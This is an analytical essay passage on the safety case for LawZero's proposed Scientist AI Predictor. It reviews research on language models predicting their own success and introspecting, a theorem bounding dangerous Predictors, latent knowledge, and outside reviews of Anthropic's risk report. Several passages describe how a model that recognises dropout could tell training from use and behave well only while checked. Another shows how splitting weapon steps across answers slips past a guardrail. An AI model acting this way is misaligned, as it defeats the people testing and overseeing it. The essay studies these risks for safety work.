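The calculation itself provides another kind of evidence when the Explainer proposes several sets of intermediate statements about the same question, because the resulting probabilities can be compared. Suppose five sets give probabilities of 2%, 3%, 3%, 3% and 4% that one drug causes liver failure. For another drug, they give 0%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 12%. The average is 3% for both, but its standard error, which measures how much it would vary with a different sample of explanations, is about 0.3 percentage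 points for the first drug and 2.3 for the second. The second average depends heavily on how often the Explainer proposes the explanation behind the 12%, perhaps a harmful breakdown product.

This disagreement appears before anyone sees the answer, so the answer's effects on the world can't distort it. Training might distort it, if it rewarded the explanations for agreeing with one another whether or not they were right.

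Agreement across sets is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the sets may lack the same crucial explanation. If that explanation turns up in 10% of sets, the chance that all of them lack it is 59% with five sets, 12% with 20, and about 0.5% with 50. More sampling therefore helps when the Explainer seldom generates the explanation. If the Explainer never generates it, any number of sets can agree on a misleading answer.

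### How well language models judge their own chances

Nobody has built a full Predictor, so experiments on self-knowledge have used language models, most of them trained as assistants. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know". According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), their work showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

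Later studies asked models to predict their success at longer tasks, and the models predicted less well. A model's estimates are calibrated if they match its success rate, and they discriminate if they are higher for the tasks it will complete than for the ones it will fail. Researchers often measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

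Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models tended to improve.

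They then gave each model nine programming contracts, one after another, which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models could see how their earlier attempts had gone, yet at the end all of them still expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and its profits rose, but it got no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

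Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' predictions either. In a third experiment, models estimated their chances of success after every step of a longer programming task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than at the start at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

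For each of 100 harder programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the model for the probability of success, either before the attempt or after showing it the finished code.

| Model | Average predicted success, after seeing the code | Actual success | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after seeing the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
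| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models discriminated slightly worse after seeing the code, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring even when it is wrong. With only 100 tasks, though, each model's difference, taken alone, could be due to chance.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. A user who knows that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds 35% of the time can lower its estimates accordingly. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard adjustment of this kind cut the model's average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the adjustment leaves the order of the estimates unchanged, so the user still has little idea which attempts will succeed. It also relies on past results, so it has all the difficulties of track records.

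Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for successes and failures about equally, so they were no better at telling the two apart. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for failures more than those for successes, but with so few tasks this too could be chance.

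Agreement between the models was sometimes a bad sign. Before the attempt, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, because the models were all too optimistic. When told to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The models in both studies are about a year old or more, and current ones may assess themselves more accurately. The results still show that a system can be quite good at a task without being good at predicting its own success.

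### Whether a model knows more than an observer could infer

A model may describe itself accurately without special knowledge of itself. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts this kind of knowledge with hunger, which people notice without having to watch their own behaviour.

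Song and colleagues define introspection in AI as a process that gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computing or less. This is a useful standard for questions we ask a system about itself, because if an outsider can answer equally well with no more computing, asking the system adds nothing, and the outsider's answer may be easier to trust.

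Binder and colleagues found evidence of such an advantage in 2024. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, according to the summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). But *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage was often limited to simple settings and didn't consistently extend to unfamiliar tasks.

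Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. They prompted four models to write a factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then to report whether their temperature was high or low. The answers were nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting, so they were evidently based on the sentence. In a second experiment, models estimated their own temperature no better than another model's from the same text, and neither estimate was more accurate than guessing.

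Models may contain useful signals that don't appear in the text they produce. Ashuach and colleagues looked for these with probes, which are simple programs trained to make predictions from a network's internal activity. One probe used a model's activity as it processed a question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. Another made the same prediction from a different model's activity on the same question. On the full sets of questions, the other model's activity was usually just as informative.

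The likely reason is that models tend to find the same questions hard. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right. On these, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones. They suggest that the activity reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory.

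If the same holds for a Predictor, its internal signals might show that it has little information about a drug. They would be less likely to show that it failed to connect two records it does have, which seems more like a reasoning mistake.

### Disturbing a model's internal activity

Other researchers change a model's internal activity and test whether it can report the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic describes adding the activity pattern for a concept to a model while it is doing something else, then asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

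If a model misses 80% of injected concepts but almost never reports one falsely, its reports are strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half the trials. When the model reports one, they can be almost certain that the report is right. When it reports nothing, the probability of an injection falls only from 50% to about 44%.

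Researchers also disagree about what the reports mean. Adding the pattern for a concept makes a model more likely to use related words, so it might answer correctly without noticing anything. Or the text might look unusual to the altered model, which could then infer that something is wrong. Anthropic claims only a limited, functional kind of introspective awareness, and notes that its tests are unlike anything models encounter in training or use.

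Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero avoid the problem of related words by adding disturbances that have no meaning. One, called dropout, sets randomly chosen parts of a model's activity to zero, and the other adds random noise. The researchers disturbed eight openly available models while they processed one of two sentences, then asked them which sentence it was. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model reached an accuracy of about 80% or more, and most reached 100%.

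To check that the models weren't just drawn to the disturbed sentence, the researchers ran control trials with easy, unrelated questions, such as which sentence was about animals. The models answered correctly until the disturbance became very strong, so the researchers used only levels at which accuracy on these questions stayed at 95% or higher.

They then gave the models a single sentence and asked whether a disturbance had occurred. When there was no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest level of disturbance, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. For those models, a yes multiplied the odds of a disturbance by at least 5 for dropout and 7 for noise. That is much stronger evidence than a yes in the example of the 1,000 Predictors, which multiplied the odds by 1.06.

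Naming the disturbance was much harder, and accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the choices. When asked to choose between "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always chose "dropout", and it identified even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. When the choices were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise 86.7% of the time. The information was available inside the network, but a bias towards the word "dropout" had kept it almost entirely out of the answers.

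These results don't establish privileged access as Song and colleagues define it. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could also tell the two disturbances apart, so an outsider able to read the models' activity would probably do as well. The models' ability to connect the disturbance to a word for it is the surprising part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

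### What carries over to a Predictor

The percentages probably don't apply to the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues would train it to match an ideal posterior instead of to continue text or please users, and they don't plan to build it from an existing language model. Both choices make overconfidence less likely. Anthropic warns that language models may have learned from human writing how introspective people talk. A Predictor would treat such writing as claims that people made, so it should be less likely to imitate it. It would also lack memory, so it could learn from recent failures only if somebody included them in the query, as the researchers did with the programming contracts.

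If a Predictor estimates its own approximation error, developers can still compare it with an outsider by training a separate error predictor on the same information and seeing which does better. They could also give the outside program access to the Predictor's internal activity. The program might then capture information that the Predictor's answers leave out, as "jitter" did for Qwen3-32B.

The timing rule also makes this kind of self-knowledge harder to acquire, because a dataset completed before training starts can't contain measurements of the finished network's activity. A Predictor could learn from records of its predecessor how that network's activity related to its errors, but a new network may represent the same information differently. During training, developers could generate exercises in which they disturb the network and ask it what they did. These exercises wouldn't reward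 the network for its effects on the world, but they would add data that the fixed dataset lacks.

Even good detection of disturbances may not help much with reliability. In the LawZero experiments, the researchers introduced the disturbance. But a network that fails to connect two records, or that has never encountered the gene variant, may be working normally, with nothing unusual to detect.

The ability could also make outside tests less trustworthy. Developers often apply dropout during training and switch it off afterwards, so a network that can recognise dropout may be able to detect whether it is in training, whatever the query contains. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that trusting tests of a model's behaviour will require making sure that the model can't detect this. Developers who train a Predictor to report on its internal activity would therefore have to keep conditions the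 same in training, testing and use, or they might enable a hidden agent to behave well only while someone is checking.

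## Whether it can say that deploying it would raise the risk of catastrophe

The question "Would deploying this system raise the risk of catastrophe?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what counts as a catastrophe, by when it would have to happen, who will use the system, and what would happen if it were not deployed.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of the harm event, H, to the designers. H could be that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, or that it has concentrated money, computing or political power in one actor's hands. Choosing H well is very difficult, but a flaw in the wording of H does less damage than a flaw in an agent's goal. Training would push an agent to exploit a flaw in its goal, whereas H only affects what the guardrail blocks and how the designers analyse the system.

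The period H over which the risk is measured also matters. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year without the system and 0.2% with it. Deployment adds 0.1 percentage points over one year and about one point over ten years, but the rise in log-odds is almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.70. A_safe, the paper's limit on the risk from a whole deployment, is set in log-odds. A designer who keeps the same limit but extends H from one year to ten would therefore allow about ten times as much added risk.

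The paper compares deployment with a system that withholds every answer. The trained network exists in both cases, so the risk that someone steals it and runs it without the guardrail largely cancels out. A regulator who wants to know whether anyone should build the system needs a different baseline. The choice of baseline can even reverse the answer, because deployment lowers the risk if users of a system that withheld every answer would turn to a more dangerous rival. However, the rival's developer may be making the same argument.

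Developers already divide the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals separately with misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Its section on misalignment separates the company's own use of its models from outside use. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its public release. By the time a model is released, the company's own staff may have been using it for some time.

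### How small increases add up

In the earlier guardrail example, an answer that took the risk of harm from 0.10% to 0.15%, a rise of about 0.41 in log-odds, passed a threshold of 0.5. Suppose the system releases ten answers that each have this effect, and that the effects add. Each answer multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and

1.5^10 ≈ 58,

so the risk rises from 0.1% to about 5.5%. After 20 such answers it is about 77%. The guardrail approves every one of them, because it compares the risk after the next answer with the risk at that moment, and not with the original 0.1%.

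The effects of separate answers may not simply add up. If ten people ask the same question, the tenth answer may make no difference. If ten people each ask for one step of a weapon design and then pool the answers, every step may look harmless on its own. The guardrail could catch the last step if its input included the other nine, but the Predictor is stateless, so the Scaffold would have to keep the records and link the ten accounts.

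Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must establish the link between single answers and the whole deployment separately. Even a guardrail that used the ideal posterior could approve a harmful series of answers. They add the condition

a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe,

where a_H is the rise in the log-odds of H over the whole deployment, compared with withholding every answer. The condition requires that a system using the ideal posterior would stay within the limit, and developers have to check it or assume it.

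One option is to divide the limit equally among a fixed number of answers. If the limit is 0.5 and the system will release 1,000 answers, each may add 0.0005. At a risk of 0.1%, the guardrail would have to distinguish 0.1% from 0.10005%, and the evidence about a single answer will rarely be that precise. The paper also mentions a running budget, which would let some answers use more of the limit than others, and a count that restarts with each episode. Restarting the count is only safe if the harm doesn't carry over from one episode to the next. Someone who collects one step of a weapon design each day would get past a count that restarts daily.

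AI models can already judge the safety of single conversations quite well. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude assess each conversation right after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the classifier would agree by 78. The researchers could measure these rates because they had many conversations and a second classifier to compare with, but a deployment happens once, and nobody has a list of similar deployments with known outcomes.

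### A theorem about training

A user could still describe the system to the Predictor and ask how likely H is with and without deployment. But a Predictor whose mistakes let harmful answers past the guardrail would probably make the same mistakes here and indicate that deployment was safe.

The safety argument in the 2026 paper doesn't use that report. Bengio and colleagues define a Predictor Q as dangerous if

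logit P_n(H | do(deploy Q with its guardrail)) − logit P_n(H | do(withhold every answer)) > A_safe.

Both probabilities come from the ideal posterior, P_n. The Predictor's answers matter only because people will read them and the guardrail will act on them. Suppose the ideal posterior puts the risk at 0.1% if the system withholds every answer and 5.5% if it doesn't. With a limit of 0.5, the Predictor is dangerous, even if its own estimate is 0.1% in both cases. Another Predictor might be safe even if it wrongly estimates that its deployment would be disastrous.

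Nobody can compute the ideal posterior, so nobody can apply this definition directly to a particular Predictor. The theorem is instead about how often training produces a dangerous one. Training involves chance, since the network starts with random settings and learns from examples in a random order, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors. After any number of training steps, t,

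Pr(the Predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors refer to bands of possible Predictors, grouped by training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. Among networks with random initial settings, some fraction of each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

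The proof is short. A trained Predictor falls into one of the bands, and within each band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of these chances, so it can't exceed that bound either. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small, and the paper acknowledges that neither can be computed directly in practice.

An appendix gives a simpler result that needs neither factor. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so deploying it should become as safe as deploying the ideal posterior. But real training stops before reaching that point, and the theorem is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that result.

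### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because the harms they consider require many mistakes that fit together, or very large ones. They give the example of a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the Predictor would have to misjudge the danger at each important step. Suppose this takes 100 mistakes for each of 100 users, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of them. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be

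0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

The paper presents the 1% as purely illustrative and, importantly, notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has learned that agreeing with a user never does harm. That misconception could cause all 10,000 mistakes without any hidden plan, and the dangerous fraction would then be about one in 1,000.

The appendix gives a more careful geometric argument, which treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which bear on the harm. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 100 of them matter. On average, a random direction has 1% of its squared length in those 100. If a Predictor is dangerous only when that share reaches 10%, the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous is below 10^(−313) by the paper's formula.

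This result depends on the errors pointing in random directions. The paper concedes that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where many Predictors have nearly the same loss. That seems a real possibility for questions about catastrophe, since most of them have no observed outcome that could correct a mistake.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training, which contains no signal that leads towards dangerous Predictors. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident, if they shared some feature that training favours. The paper suggests looking for such features by comparing Predictors with similar losses and checking whether any information available to the training procedure, such as the size of its adjustments, predicts which of them underestimate harm.

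Such an accident may be plausible. Training a neural network may strongly favour simple rules, such as "this kind of conversation is always safe". Predictors that follow this rule could then be far more common after training than among random networks with the same loss, even though nothing in the training rewarded harm.

Searching for dangerous Predictors could refute the claim that they are rare but could not prove it, and the search would be hard to run. Random networks almost never perform well enough to reach the same bands as trained ones, so testers would struggle to sample from those bands. Bengio and colleagues point to methods from statistical physics that might help. Testers also can't compute the ideal posterior, so they would need a substitute, such as hazards whose outcomes they know but have kept out of the dataset.

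### What the theorem leaves out

The definition of "dangerous" depends on the ideal posterior giving the hazard enough probability. If no hypothesis covers some way of causing a catastrophe, the ideal posterior will give it too little probability, and a Predictor that causes a catastrophe that way may not count as dangerous. A saboteur could create the same problem by manipulating the dataset, but the paper does not address such attacks.

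The theorem also leaves out isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agentic systems built on the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors. A government that asks whether deployment would raise the risk of catastrophe wants all of these included. Suppose the theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor to one in a million, while misuse has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and agents built on the Predictor have a 0.1% chance. The total risk is then about 0.3%, and making the theorem's limit a thousand times lower would hardly change it.

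LawZero concludes from the paper that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This is plausible for the risk that the theorem covers, since a Predictor that matched the ideal posterior exactly could not deviate from it to pursue a hidden plan. But a more accurate Predictor is also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, so preventing misuse depends on the guardrail and on control over who can run the network.

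### Answers that report what people would conclude

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. A network may learn something about the world that never appears in its answers, because it has learned to answer questions by working out what people would conclude. When people are right, this produces the same answers as reporting what the network has learned, so training on questions people can check doesn't distinguish the two methods.

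Suppose a network has inferred from purchasing records that clinics will drop their liver tests if it releases a figure of 3% for a drug. Human reviewers with the same records would miss this. If someone asks how likely the release is to cause serious harm, a network trained to report what it has learned might output 2%, while one trained to predict the reviewers' conclusion would output 1%. Nobody would notice the difference until the clinics had stopped testing. This problem is even more likely with a question about a whole deployment, which people ask because they can't work out the answer themselves.

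Scientist AI's first defence is to store claims separately from facts and treat whether each claim is true as a separate, hidden variable. Even LawZero's statements about Scientist AI would therefore count only as claims.

Bengio and colleagues expect this variable to acquire the right meaning because one underlying fact can explain many different records. A drug's toxicity, for example, explains laboratory measurements, doctors' warnings in several languages and perhaps a manufacturer's silence. A variable that meant "experts would call this drug toxic" would explain the warnings but not the measurements, so it would fit the data less well.

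This defence looks weaker for the question about catastrophe. Before deployment, no one can have measured its effects, and many of the most relevant records are people's opinions about AI. A variable that meant "informed people expect this system to be dangerous" might explain those opinions about as well as one that meant "this system is dangerous".

The second defence is that an auditor can read and check the Explainer's intermediate statements, such as "clinics will drop their liver tests". The paper admits that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words, and that this wouldn't violate its definition of epistemic caution. It argues that the safety case doesn't require fully solving this problem, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it produces a coordinated pattern of underestimates, which the theorem is supposed to make improbable. The safety case therefore still depends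 heavily on whether dangerous Predictors are rare.

### Whether a program can judge another program's harm

A more general objection is that no program can reliably tell whether another program is harmful. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) derives this from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

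Suppose somebody had a perfect harm detector. For any program T, they could write a second program that runs T in isolation and does something harmful if and only if T stops. They could then apply the detector to the second program to learn whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T, so there is no perfect harm detector.

The proof shows that no single method can judge every program correctly. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge, and a program that adds two numbers and stops is plainly harmless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful AI, also describes the result as holding only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that engineers could not use these methods on a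 superintelligence, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

One of the paper's examples shows how much people can find out without a general method. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping among machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the best five-state machine known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

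The Predictor is also far from meeting the conditions of the proof. Each pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. The guardrail needs a probability instead of a certain verdict, and it can withhold an answer when the estimate is too uncertain, though this will block some harmless answers. The main difficulty is predicting what people will do with the answers, which has little to do with the halting problem. An agent that used the Predictor while writing and running its own programs would be closer to the case in the proof.

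### How outsiders review such claims now

For existing AI models, developers argue that deployment is safe and outsiders review the argument. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report rests on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One supporting claim is that training is somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Like the theorem, this is an argument about what training tends to produce.

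The section also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the risk assessment. If a misaligned Claude would have been just as likely to approve the assessment, Claude's approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Specific criticisms would be more useful because other people could check them.

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on evidence that the safeguards or training worked. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

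Nobody could call a successful Scientist AI safe on the grounds that it isn't capable enough to do much harm, because its Predictor is supposed to understand the world better than the people who consult it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none.

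METR had much more access for its next assessments, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could check less of the reasoning this time, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

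Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Scientist AI's safety case is better than most on the second point because it names the quantities that have to be small. A reviewer could ask LawZero for evidence about C_bad, R_shell and the total effect of many approved answers, and could reject the case if the evidence was poor. But the reviewer would currently have no reliable way to measure any of the three.
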